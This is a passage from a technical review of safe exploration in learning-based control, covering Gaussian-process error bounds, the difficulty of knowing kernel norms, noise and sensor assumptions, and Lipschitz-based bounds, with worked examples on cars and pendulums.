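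Koller and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum, starting from 25 measurements inside the safe region, and compared plans of one to five steps by how much information the controller gathered. With one-step plans, the controller could go only one step outside the safe region, and learning soon levelled off. Four-step plans gathered the most. With five steps, the uncertainty about the final state was so large that the controller explored too cautiously at first. In a second test, the controller also planned a separate trajectory for performance, which had to share only its first action with the return plan. This gathered more information at every length except one step. Koller and colleagues, too, set β to 2. The theoretical value would widen the ellipsoids and probably make long plans even harder to certify.

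### Exploring without resets

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that their algorithm explores enough, but the proof assumes that the system can get to any state in the certified region whenever the algorithm needs a measurement there. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this amounts to resetting the system by hand at each step. Koller and colleagues' controller can run without resets, but they don't prove that it learns enough to perform well.

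*Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves both safety and sufficient learning for one uninterrupted run. Its controller considers every dynamics function that still fits the error bounds. For safety, a plan must meet the constraints and end in the safe region under all of these functions. For learning, the plan must also, under at least one of them, pass through a state where the error bound is still wide.

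The real system may not go where the optimistic function predicts, but the controller learns something either way. Suppose that a deviation neither grows nor shrinks from one step to the next and that there is no noise. If the bound were narrower than 0.1 at every step, the real trajectory could end at most 1 away from the planned one after ten steps. So if they differ by more, the system must have passed through a state where the bound was wider than 0.1, and the measurement there is informative. If they differ by less, the system has ended up close to the planned end state, where the bound is wide. The width of the bound can change only at a limited rate between states, so it is also wide where the system ended up, and the measurement there is informative too.

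For the second case to work, the controller has to aim for states where the bound is much wider than 0.1. If the width can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the controller must aim for a width of at least 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1. Exploration stops when no safe plan reaches such a state, so the model may still be uncertain by up to 1.1 in places. If deviations grow by 20% a step instead, the required width is about 2.7. A fine tolerance over a long horizon therefore needs very accurate measurements.

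Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system meets its constraints at every step and comes within a user-chosen tolerance of optimal in finite time. The noise must be bounded, and it limits how small the tolerance can be. The proof covers only policies that the controller can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, a racing controller won't find a faster safe line through a bend if every line between it and the current one hits the barrier. Prajapat and colleagues applied a sampling-based version of the method to autonomous racing and to drone flight under aerodynamic effects, and report rapid convergence to optimal policies without loss of safety.

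### A budget for expected cost

Much recent work asks for less. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, every step has a reward and a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total cost within a budget D:

J_c(π, f) = E[c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + …] ≤ D.

The expectation is over the starting state and the randomness of the system. Suppose a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and D = 0.01. A car that crashes in one drive out of a hundred satisfies the constraint exactly, and it will crash about ten times in 1,000 drives. Vignola and colleagues state that the constraint doesn't limit the cost of every individual run. Since costs can't be negative, at most one run in ten can cost ten times the budget or more, but nothing stronger follows from the average alone.

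The failure probability δ in these theorems now covers the data and the learning process. With probability at least 1 − δ, the *expected* cost stays within the budget in every episode, but even then the actual cost of an individual episode can exceed it.

ActSafe, published by Yarden As and colleagues in 2025, gives a guarantee of this type. According to Vignola and colleagues and to Wendl and colleagues, it first explores within the safety constraint without regard to reward, then switches to maximising reward. Its proof covers the quality of the final policy, so performance may be poor during exploration. The constraint must hold for the worst dynamics function consistent with the data, which is generally intractable to find. Vignola and colleagues say that methods like ActSafe approximate this function with heuristics and so lose the original guarantee.

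SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a conservative policy that is safe under every dynamics function considered possible at the outset, rather than searching for the worst such function. Engineers might get this policy from a simulator or old data. Before each exploratory action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the conservative policy took over after that action. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over. SOOPER trains its exploratory policy on the learned model, where an episode ends when the conservative policy would have to take over. The exploratory policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned, so it gains by finding better routes that don't trigger a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in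 reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which limits poor performance during learning as well as at the end.

The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty to each step's cost, equal to the model's standard deviation times a constant. The theorem's constant is very large. It is about 18,000 for a system with four state coordinates, a cost of at most 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 6, and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before). A model standard deviation of only 0.001 then adds 18 to the cost of every step and 1,800 to the discounted total, although the true total cannot exceed 100. With this constant, the system would keep using the conservative policy until the model was extremely accurate.

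The experiments replaced the GP with several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as the uncertainty. In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the conservative policy on the wrong dynamics and then continued learning on the right ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout in all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within it. It also worked when the controller saw only small greyscale images of a pole on a cart. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the budget over five repetitions. The simulated costs are averages over 128 runs, which is the right way to estimate an expected cost but gives little information about the worst runs.

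### Requiring safety in every sampled model

Instead of searching for the worst dynamics function, Vignola and colleagues draw M random functions from the GP prior and accept a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under every one of them. If one of the samples is close enough to the true dynamics, the reduction covers the effect of the remaining difference on cost, and the policy is safe on the real system. As data come in, the algorithm clips each sample to the current error bounds, which never moves it further from the true dynamics as long as the bounds hold.

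The number of samples has to be large enough that at least one is likely to be close. A random draw from the GP stays within a distance ζ of its mean everywhere with probability exp(−φ), where φ depends on the kernel and increases as ζ shrinks. The true dynamics differ from the mean by a function whose RKHS norm is at most B, which lowers the chance of a close match by a factor of at most exp(−B²/2). With d state coordinates, all d have to match, so one sample is close with probability at least p = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)). All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Setting this to at most δ gives

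M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

This treats the true dynamics as fixed, as in the frequentist setting, so it doesn't assume that they resemble a typical draw.

With δ = 0.01 and φ = 0, the most favourable case, the formula requires about 13,700 samples for four coordinates and B = 2, and about 2 × 10²² for one coordinate and B = 10. In reality φ is never 0. If one draw in seven stayed within ζ of the mean, φ would be about 2, and the four-coordinate case would need about 41 million samples.

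ζ has to be tiny because the budget is reduced by ζ√d T²C/σ, where d is the number of coordinates, T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With d = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, the reduction is 200,000ζ. To keep it below 1, some sample has to lie within five millionths of the true dynamics everywhere, so φ would be far above 2.

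Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with GPs and 5 with neural networks. In the four-coordinate example, still with φ = 0, the formula guarantees only about a 1% chance that one of 30 samples is close. They call the formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. One likely reason is that the proof requires a sample close to the truth everywhere, whereas a policy is safe if its cost under one of the sampled models is at least as high as its cost on the real system. No theorem guarantees that 30 samples will include such a model.

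In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds for each, the GP version performed nearly optimally and kept the estimated cost within the budget in every episode. A version that checked the constraint only on the GP's mean prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks, so accounting for epistemic uncertainty helped. The algorithm also explored more efficiently than ActSafe on the pendulum. It requires each policy to encounter enough model uncertainty and otherwise maximises reward, whereas ActSafe spends its first episodes only on exploration.

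These main experiments drew a fresh random value from the GP at every step, whereas the proof follows one sampled function through the whole episode. Drawing fresh values treats successive errors as independent, which can understate the total error, as the braking example shows. Vignola and colleagues compared the two methods and saw no violations with either, so the independence assumption did no visible harm in these two small systems. A third method, which drew new functions from the updated GP in every episode, led to small violations on the cart task. The planner also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward when a policy broke the constraints, rather than strictly enforcing them.

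For their hardware experiment, Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of race car as Wendl and colleagues, controlled 60 times a second. To compensate for delays, they gave the model several past measurements as well as the current one, 45 numbers in all. They considered this too many for a GP and used five neural networks instead. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 real transitions to train the networks, and the algorithm then learned over 75 episodes, repeated with three seeds. The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The algorithm improved on the starting policy and kept the average cost within the budget, while the version that used only the mean estimate had higher costs during training. Vignola and colleagues say the neural version is a heuristic and "does not inherit the GP theorems".

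## Can anyone know the kernel and the norm that the bound requires?

The error bound requires a kernel that suits the dynamics and a limit B on the RKHS norm of the true function, both of which must come from outside the data. Most published systems avoid this problem by replacing the computed β with a constant, as Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues did, but then the theorem no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues list other systems that set β to 2, 3 or 4. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that most algorithms in its field still use a constant β.

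Most of the evidence on what a wrong β does comes from that field, safe Bayesian optimization. An engineer tunes a machine's settings by trial, for example how strongly a brake controller reacts, and must never try a setting whose score falls below a safety threshold. A GP models the unknown function f from settings to scores, with the same error bound as for a dynamics model. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings known to be safe. It adds neighbouring settings once it can establish that they are safe too, using the lower end of the error bound and a limit on how fast f can change.

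### Unsafe runs with a guessed β

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a known norm of 10. They generated the functions on the interval from −2 to 2, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, at random inputs between 0 and 1, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each. On average, the function left the band μ ± 2σ somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

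The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average. It would have been about 4,450 if the bound had either always or never failed for each function, so β = 2 probably worked for most functions and failed nearly every time for the rest. A likely reason is that the data covered only a quarter of the interval. Far from the data, the band runs from −2 to 2, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10. The first term of the computed β is the norm, so the valid β in this test is above 10.

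A band that fails somewhere doesn't always cause an accident, because the algorithm may never try an input there. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of this kind, from random safe starting points. With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe input. With the computed β, the true norm and δ = 0.01, none did. They then kept the computed β but used an incorrect norm of 2.5, and 1,338 runs tried an unsafe input, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100.

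These rates are for one function and would differ for another. But SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid limit on the slope of f in all three cases, which is more than most engineers would have. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that constants like 2 have worked in published experiments. A researcher who can tolerate a few crashes can raise β until they stop, but an engineer who must avoid every crash cannot tune it this way.

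### Why the data give no upper limit on the norm

Suppose first that the measurements have no noise. Many functions pass through the measured points, and one of them, s, has the smallest norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the relation

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

We can compute ‖s‖ from the data, but the last term depends on the values of f between and beyond the measured points, so ‖s‖ is only a lower bound on the norm.

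For example, if a single measurement gives the value 2 and k(x, x) = 1, then s is one copy of the kernel with weight 2, and its norm is 2. The true function might also contain a copy with weight 50, centred ten length scales away. That copy changes the measured value by about 10⁻²⁰, too little for any sensor to detect, but raises the norm to about 50. More measurements don't remove the difficulty. For any finite set of inputs, the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel contains a function that is zero at all of them but not everywhere, and adding any multiple of it to f leaves the data unchanged. With noise, even the lower bound can fail, because the GP's mean fits some of the noise and so has a positive norm even if f is zero everywhere.

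One workaround is to multiply the computed norm by a safety factor, but choosing that factor amounts to guessing how the function behaves where nobody has measured it. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) mentions this option but says that finding a reliable bound that isn't too conservative is an open problem.

### Why engineering knowledge doesn't help

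Before testing a car, engineers know, for example, the hardest it can brake and roughly how its deceleration varies with speed. These facts limit the size and slope of f. A norm bound also limits size and slope, but limits on size and slope don't bound the norm, because a small, gently sloping function can have a huge norm.

The function f can be split into waves of different frequencies. For many kernels, the squared norm is the sum of the waves' energies, weighted by a factor that increases with frequency. Under a squared exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength is one length scale has about 19,000 times the norm of a slow wave of the same height and extent. A ripple with a ten-thousandth of the slow wave's height therefore has nearly twice its norm. Brake tests would not detect such a ripple, and an engineer could not say whether f contains it.

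Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and conclude that, except in trivial cases, none of them can be used to calculate it from realistic prior knowledge. The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues give exact norms for sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, which are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness.

Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example with one measurement, raising B from 2 to 100 widens the error bound at the measured input from 0.57 to 10.3, and the system would need more than 300 measurements at that input to get back to 0.57. The problem is worse at untried inputs. With B = 100, the function could change by 10 within a tenth of a length scale, so hardly any new setting can pass the safety check.

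*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which B is five times the true norm and the algorithm can't certify any setting as safe, so it never takes a sample. Even this much caution isn't certain to be enough, because without a way to relate the norm to the machine, nobody knows whether a B of 100 is too large or too small.

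### The wrong length scale

B is meaningful only if f belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel, and a wrong length scale can put f outside it. For squared exponential kernels, a longer length scale gives a smaller space of functions. Suppose f is one copy of the kernel with length scale 1, which has norm 1. If the engineer assumes a length scale of 1.4, the norm of f rises to 1.9, and at 1.42 it is infinite, so no value of B is valid.

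Choosing the wrong family of kernels can have the same effect. In Wenzel and colleagues' examples, the V-shaped function |x| has norm 1.53 under the roughest of the three Matérn kernels and infinite norm under the other two.

Tokmak and colleagues (2025) reply that, for many kernels, some function in the RKHS is arbitrarily close to the true one. This is correct, but as the approximation improves, its norm grows without limit, so the engineer still has no value of B to use in the bound. Assuming too short a length scale is safer, since the true function then stays inside the space, but σ rises quickly away from the data and the system needs many more measurements.

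Engineers often fit the length scale to the data while the system is learning, and Fiedler and colleagues say that theoretical guarantees for this are only slowly emerging. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes reports of safety violations caused by wrong GP settings. Many studies therefore fix the settings in advance, but the review adds that it isn't always clear how to choose them for an unknown function. The appendix of *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) varies the length scale in an antenna-tuning problem. The change that widened the region the algorithm considered safe increased both exploration and the risk of choosing unsafe antenna settings.

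In 2019, Berkenkamp and two colleagues proposed shrinking the kernel's length scale and raising the norm bound B on a fixed schedule, so that the function space eventually contains the true function. According to Tokmak and colleagues, the method doesn't provide safety or show when the space has become large enough. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) adds that the schedule doesn't depend on the data and leads to too much exploration.

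### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, try to estimate the norm bound B instead of guessing it. Their algorithm generates thousands of random functions that all pass through the measured points, up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of 100 copies of the kernel. The data determine some of the weights, and the algorithm draws the others at random between −1 and 1. The norm of each function is easy to compute. The algorithm requires B to be at least the average of these norms, plus a margin because it has drawn only finitely many functions.

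By the theorem, B is then valid with probability at least 1 − δ if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

Tokmak and colleagues say that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the range of the random weights is too narrow. They tested a narrow range, with weights of at most 0.04 and a true norm of 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried an unsafe setting, while PACSBO stayed safe. But PACSBO also gets a first estimate from a small neural network trained to predict norms. The network may have kept it safe, in which case the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

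The 2025 paper proves more. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards roughly the 78 with the largest norms, and uses the next largest norm as B. It assumes that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that B is valid with probability at least 90% and that the whole run is safe with probability at least 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when the norm is known.

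The proof that B is valid throughout a run also looks doubtful. B is the smallest estimate so far, and each estimate has up to a 10% chance of being too low. The smallest of many such estimates is the most likely to be too low, which is the winner's curse again.

The algorithm did better in experiments than this guarantee requires. Among 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, it underestimated the norm only twice. But those functions were also sums of kernel copies with random centres and weights, much like the ones the algorithm generates, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of functions. Six simulated control tasks are more informative. In each, the researchers trained a policy, then changed the task, for example by adding wind to a moon landing, and let the algorithm adjust the policy. The algorithm stayed safe and improved the reward in all six. SafeOpt often violated the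 safety limit with a low B, and mostly explored too little or stopped early with a high B. On a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

The new assumption is easier to use but not much easier to defend. Instead of choosing B, the engineer has to choose how many kernel copies to add and how large their weights may be. Tokmak and colleagues concede that a frequentist function is fixed, that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, and that their setting is therefore essentially Bayesian. So the engineer still has to argue that the machine resembles a typical random function, as with the bound of Lederer and colleagues. Unlike a fixed guess, however, the estimate improves with data.

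But the data come only from settings that the algorithm classifies as safe, and Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms in the unsafe regions. In their example, the setting a multiplies the state at each step. The state slowly shrinks toward zero with a = 0.9999 and grows without limit with a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a makes a huge difference to the reward. Their algorithm therefore also computes separate norms for small regions around the measurements, which avoids needless caution in the smooth parts. Where a region extends past the last measurement, the estimate again depends on the random functions.

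### Extrapolating from denser measurements

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, as far as they know, nobody can derive an upper bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound. They prefer to base safety on a limit on how fast the function changes.

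Tokmak and Fiedler then worked on the norm together in the May 2026 paper with Wenzel, which uses a theorem for kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn kernels. If f is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the missing part ‖f − s‖ shrinks like a power of h, the largest gap between measurements. The squared norm of s should therefore follow a curve of the form c − c′hᵇ. The first algorithm computes s on ever denser grids, fits this curve, and takes its value c at h = 0 as the estimate of ‖f‖². A second algorithm uses the same rate of shrinkage to estimate an upper bound.

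The estimates are very accurate on simple functions. For sin(2πx) under the smoothest kernel, the two algorithms gave 64.73 and 65.03 for a true norm of 64.69. Wenzel and colleagues say that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound when they knew the true norm, but their results include one slight underestimate, 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. They also estimated the norm of a controller for a simulated chemical reactor, fitted a model of that controller to 50 points, and found no violations of the resulting error bound on a grid of 10,000 points.

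The method requires noise-free measurements and safe access to the whole input region, and it doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and up to 6,561 (81 per variable) for functions of two. At that density, a dynamics model with four state coordinates and one action would need about 3.5 billion points. They call the algorithms heuristic to some extent, because the theorem describes the limit of an infinitely dense grid, and a finite grid would miss a narrow spike between its points.

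These conditions suit the reactor example, in which the unknown function is an existing controller that is slow to compute. Engineers can evaluate it on a computer as often as they like and use the norm to certify a faster copy. A car's dynamics are different because every measurement is noisy and a full grid of braking tests would include crashes.

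## What must be true of the noise, the sensors and the data?

Even with the right kernel and a valid norm bound B, the error bound can fail, because its proof also relies on conditions about the noise, the sensors and how the data were collected. Engineers can check most of these conditions more easily than they can check B. When a condition fails, another theorem or a correction often covers the case, though the resulting bound is usually wider.

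### Noise that moves the system

*Process noise* changes the state, while *measurement noise* changes only the reading. If a gust slows the car by an extra 0.1 m/s, that is process noise, and the next half second starts from the lower speed. The GP formulas treat the two alike because both produce data of the form y = f(x) + ε, but the safety argument depends on the difference. If all the noise is in the readings, a controller that knew f exactly could predict the next state exactly. With process noise it could not, and the reachable set has to grow at every step to allow for the noise.

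Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a deterministic system with noisy readings, as do Koller and colleagues. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) make the same assumption in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, and call determinism a good assumption for robots. Their safety filter corrects each action proposed by a learning controller as little as possible while keeping the system in a safe set. Vignola and colleagues instead assume Gaussian noise in the dynamics and exact readings of the state.

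If the process noise is Gaussian, it has no upper limit, so no controller can guarantee that the system will stay in a bounded safe set forever. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the car always keeps a margin of 0.4 m/s. The noise exceeds the margin about once in 32,000 steps, or once every four and a half hours at two steps a second. A limit on expected cost can still hold under such noise. Vignola and colleagues say that their theorem extends to sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, but the amount of data required would then grow exponentially with episode length.

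### The size and the tails of the noise

The frequentist bound depends on R, the assumed scale of the noise. Setting R too large widens the bound but keeps it valid, while setting it too small can make the bound invalid.

This is a problem when the noise depends on the state. Suppose a speed sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 on asphalt and 0.5 on gravel. In the earlier example with one measurement, R = 0.1 gave an error bound of 0.57. If the measurement came from gravel, the true error would exceed 0.57 about one time in four, although δ allows one in a hundred. Using R = 0.5 everywhere gives a valid bound of 2.05, but this is of little use because the engineer already knew that the function stays between −2 and 2. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* gives a formula that accepts a separate noise scale for every measurement, if the engineer knows the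 scales and fixed the inputs in advance.

Heavy-tailed noise loosens the bound more. The same paper cites thermal noise in resistors as an example of Gaussian noise and errors in wind power forecasts as an example of noise with heavier, *sub-exponential* tails, for which it derives a separate bound. If the engineer knows only the variance, the proof must use Chebyshev's inequality, and the multiplier on the noise term then grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of the square root of its logarithm. With 10,000 grid points and δ = 0.001, the multiplier is about 5.9 for sub-Gaussian noise and about 4,500 when only the variance is known.

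The paper tested a controller on a simulated system with one state coordinate and sub-exponential noise. With the bound for that noise, the controller found a provably safe action in 71.6% of the test states after 1,000 measurements. With the variance-only bound, or with an older bound for heavy-tailed noise, it never found one. Another approach ignores readings above a threshold, which requires a known limit on the size of f. It worked at first but failed in every test state after about 50 measurements.

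The tails are also hard to learn from data. If a sensor glitches once in 10,000 readings, a test of 1,000 readings will miss the glitch about nine times out of ten.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume that the noise is bounded and so has no tails. They argue that this is often true of physical systems, because engineers filter out extreme readings and no machine can travel an infinite distance in one time step. The GP's mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, so if the noise never exceeds σ_v in magnitude, it changes the prediction by at most σ_v times the sum of the absolute weights. This bound holds with certainty at all inputs.

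A bound that holds with certainty doesn't allow for errors averaging out. Suppose 100 measurements at one input have noise of at most 0.1, so that each gets a weight of about 0.01. The bound on the noise term is still 0.1. If the noise values are also independent with mean zero, a probabilistic bound lowers this to 0.033 at δ = 0.01, but it holds at each input separately. Reed and colleagues extend it to a region by taking the widest interval in the region. This doesn't ensure that all the intervals hold at once, so *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* classifies the result as non-uniform.

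### Biased and correlated noise

Both the martingale proof and the averaging argument need noise with mean zero. A speed sensor with a worn wheel might always read 0.1 m/s too high. In the earlier example, 100 measurements at one input shrink the error bound to 0.06. With this sensor, the true value would then lie outside the bound, and more data would shrink the bound further without correcting the bias.

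Correlation between readings has a similar but milder effect. If 100 readings each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.07. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* also covers correlated noise, if the engineer can supply an upper limit on the correlations.

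*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* requires no probabilistic assumptions about the noise, only a limit on its energy. The noise may be biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary. The paper compared this bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic bound on random functions, with independent noise of at most 0.01. The energy bound was much tighter with few measurements but stopped improving as more were added, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking. The paper warns that the shrinking intervals may be misleading if the noise is biased or correlated.

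I expect an engineer who doubts a sensor to prefer the energy bound, at least for small data sets. But the bound requires that no two measurements have exactly the same input, and the paper leaves large data sets to future work.

### What the sensors don't show

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a *fully observable* state, as do the other theorems, because the input x of the function f contains the whole state. If the car measures its distance to the wall but not its speed, it may be moving at 8 or at 12 m/s when the reading is 20 metres, so half a second later the reading will be 16 or 14 metres. Because the same reading can be followed by different readings, there is no function from one reading to the next for the GP to learn.

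With a prior model that assumes 10 m/s and 100 such readings, half of each kind, the GP formulas still give a mean prediction of 15 metres and an error bound, computed as before, of 0.06, although the true value is always a metre from the prediction. Treating the difference as noise and raising R doesn't make the safety argument valid, because a fast car stays fast and its error has the same sign at every step. After ten steps the car is 10 metres closer to the wall than predicted.

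The usual fix is to add past readings to the input. Two distances measured half a second apart give the speed if it is roughly constant, but if each distance is accurate to 0.05 metres, the speed is accurate only to 0.2 m/s. Past readings also make the input longer, and in the race car experiment of Vignola and colleagues it became too long for a GP.

The standard GP formulas treat the input x as exact and put all the noise in the output y. Suppose f has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the sensor that measures x can be off by 0.05. If the system was at x but the data record it at x̂, f(x) and f(x̂) can differ by up to 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The error bound does not include this difference.

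The difference acts as extra noise of up to 0.15 in the training data, and this noise may not average to zero. When the controller later uses the model, it again supplies x̂ while the system is at x, which adds up to another 0.15. The bound of 0.06 after 100 measurements at one input therefore becomes about 0.36, and this argument can't give a bound below about 0.30 even with more measurements. The correction requires a hard limit on the sensor error and a valid Lipschitz constant.

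Input noise is hard to avoid in data from a real run, because each measured state is the output of one step and the input of the next. Cheng and colleagues obtain their data by subtracting the known model's prediction from the next measured state. A measurement error in the current state therefore corrupts both the input and the output of the same data point, but their GP assumes independent Gaussian noise in the output only. Outside the safety literature, *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) uses a GP model that includes input noise, but a better model of the average error does not by itself provide a uniform bound.

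### Data that the controller chose, and old data

Unlike the martingale proof, theorems for independent noise and fixed inputs don't cover a controller that chooses its own data. Their proofs treat the weights in the GP's mean as fixed numbers, but the weights depend on the noise when the controller chooses inputs based on earlier measurements. Even without a planner, process noise makes a running system's inputs depend on past noise, because a gust during one step changes the state in which the next step starts. The fixed-input theorems therefore suit a test campaign that engineers plan in advance. The worst-case bounds of Reed and colleagues and of *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* hold for any noise within the assumed limits, so they also cover inputs that depend on past noise.

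Every theorem so far also assumes that f never changes. If the brakes wear and the true value falls steadily by 0.5 during the 100 measurements, the mean prediction ends up 0.25 too high, but the bound is still 0.06. If f has changed by at most D since the oldest measurement, the drift adds an error of at most D times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.5 here. This can be added to the bound. Discarding old measurements lowers D but leaves fewer data, and the engineer has to get the limit on the drift from another source.

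Many systems discard data to run faster. The computation needed for the GP's matrix inversion grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data take about a thousand times the computation. Cheng and colleagues train their GP on only the latest batch of about 1,000 points, which would cover about 17 seconds for a controller that runs 60 times a second.

A bound from one batch can still be valid, because the martingale proof may start at any measurement. The controller must divide δ among the batches, but this raises β only modestly. For 1,000 batches, β in the one-measurement example rises from 5.7 to 7.3. (Cheng and colleagues use a multiplier of 2, which they equate with 95% confidence.) But σ rises again in places that the car hasn't visited lately, so a manoeuvre that passed the safety check an hour ago may fail it now. The controller can keep its old bounds for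 those places only if f doesn't drift.

Dropping points because of their outcomes, however, selects on the noise. If a filter rejects readings far from the prediction, the remaining noise need not have mean zero. The filter may also remove the first stop on a wet road, which was the day's most informative measurement.

### One model for each coordinate

Vignola and colleagues, like most researchers, fit a separate GP to each state coordinate. Dividing δ among the coordinates keeps the error bound valid however their errors are related, but it ignores that relationship. For example, a car that loses less speed than predicted must also travel further, yet separate intervals include impossible combinations such as a faster car that travelled less far.

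The waste is greater in Vignola and colleagues' sampling theorem, where the case that needed about 13,700 samples for four coordinates needs 32 for one coordinate.

### The first measurements

The safe initial policy, which has to come from outside the data, also determines where the system can take its first measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing it from the physics model, since most of these models are accurate near the goal and less accurate further away. The system then collects its first data near the goal.

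Vignola and colleagues need an initial policy that keeps the expected cost below the budget, with some margin, under every dynamics function within B√k(x, x) of the prior model. With B = 2 and k(x, x) = 1, the policy must tolerate a model error of up to 2 in any coordinate, at any x. They say that the prior model can come from a simulator or old data, with B covering the gap to reality. The initial policy is therefore only as trustworthy as the value of B, which engineers can't derive. The data behind a prior model may also come from sources such as human drivers, who rarely brake at the limit.

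Cheng and colleagues start from a physics model that may be poor. If no available action passes the check, their filter chooses the one that violates it least. The guarantee then covers a larger set than intended, by an amount that depends on the worst violation. If the worst violation is 0.1 and the filter's strictness parameter has a typical value of 0.5, the system may go 0.2 beyond the boundary.

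The algorithm in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) needs less initial information, only one controller and one duration known to be safe. The duration can be zero if the system starts in a safe state, and the algorithm then tries gradually longer runs. It learns the probability that a given controller keeps the system safe up to a given time. The size of the process noise may depend on the state, as with a drone in turbulence.

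Each run must end where someone can reset the system, and the algorithm repeats each controller several times from fresh starting states to get independent samples. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that a batch chemical reactor may allow a reset only before an irreversible reaction starts, while drones usually allow one during training. Their method also requires bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset probabilities. It limits the probability of being unsafe at each moment, not the probability of being unsafe at some point during the run. A drone that spends a randomly timed 1% of every flight in the unsafe region satisfies a 1% limit, even though every flight enters that region.

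## Can a limit on how fast the dynamics change replace the kernel assumption?

Engineers can't derive an RKHS norm from what they know about a car, but they can often say how quickly its braking changes with speed or along the road. Several methods therefore base the safety argument on a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the measurement noise, without needing a kernel or an RKHS norm.

### Cones around the measurements

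Suppose a sensor reads yᵢ at the input xᵢ and is off by at most E. The true value f(xᵢ) is then between yᵢ − E and yᵢ + E. At a distance s from xᵢ, f can have changed by at most Ls, so it is between yᵢ − E − Ls and yᵢ + E + Ls. On a graph, these limits form a cone that widens away from the measurement. Since f has to lie inside every cone at once,

u(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + E + L‖x − xᵢ‖) and l(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − E − L‖x − xᵢ‖)

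are upper and lower bounds on f(x) at every input x. This method is *Lipschitz interpolation*.

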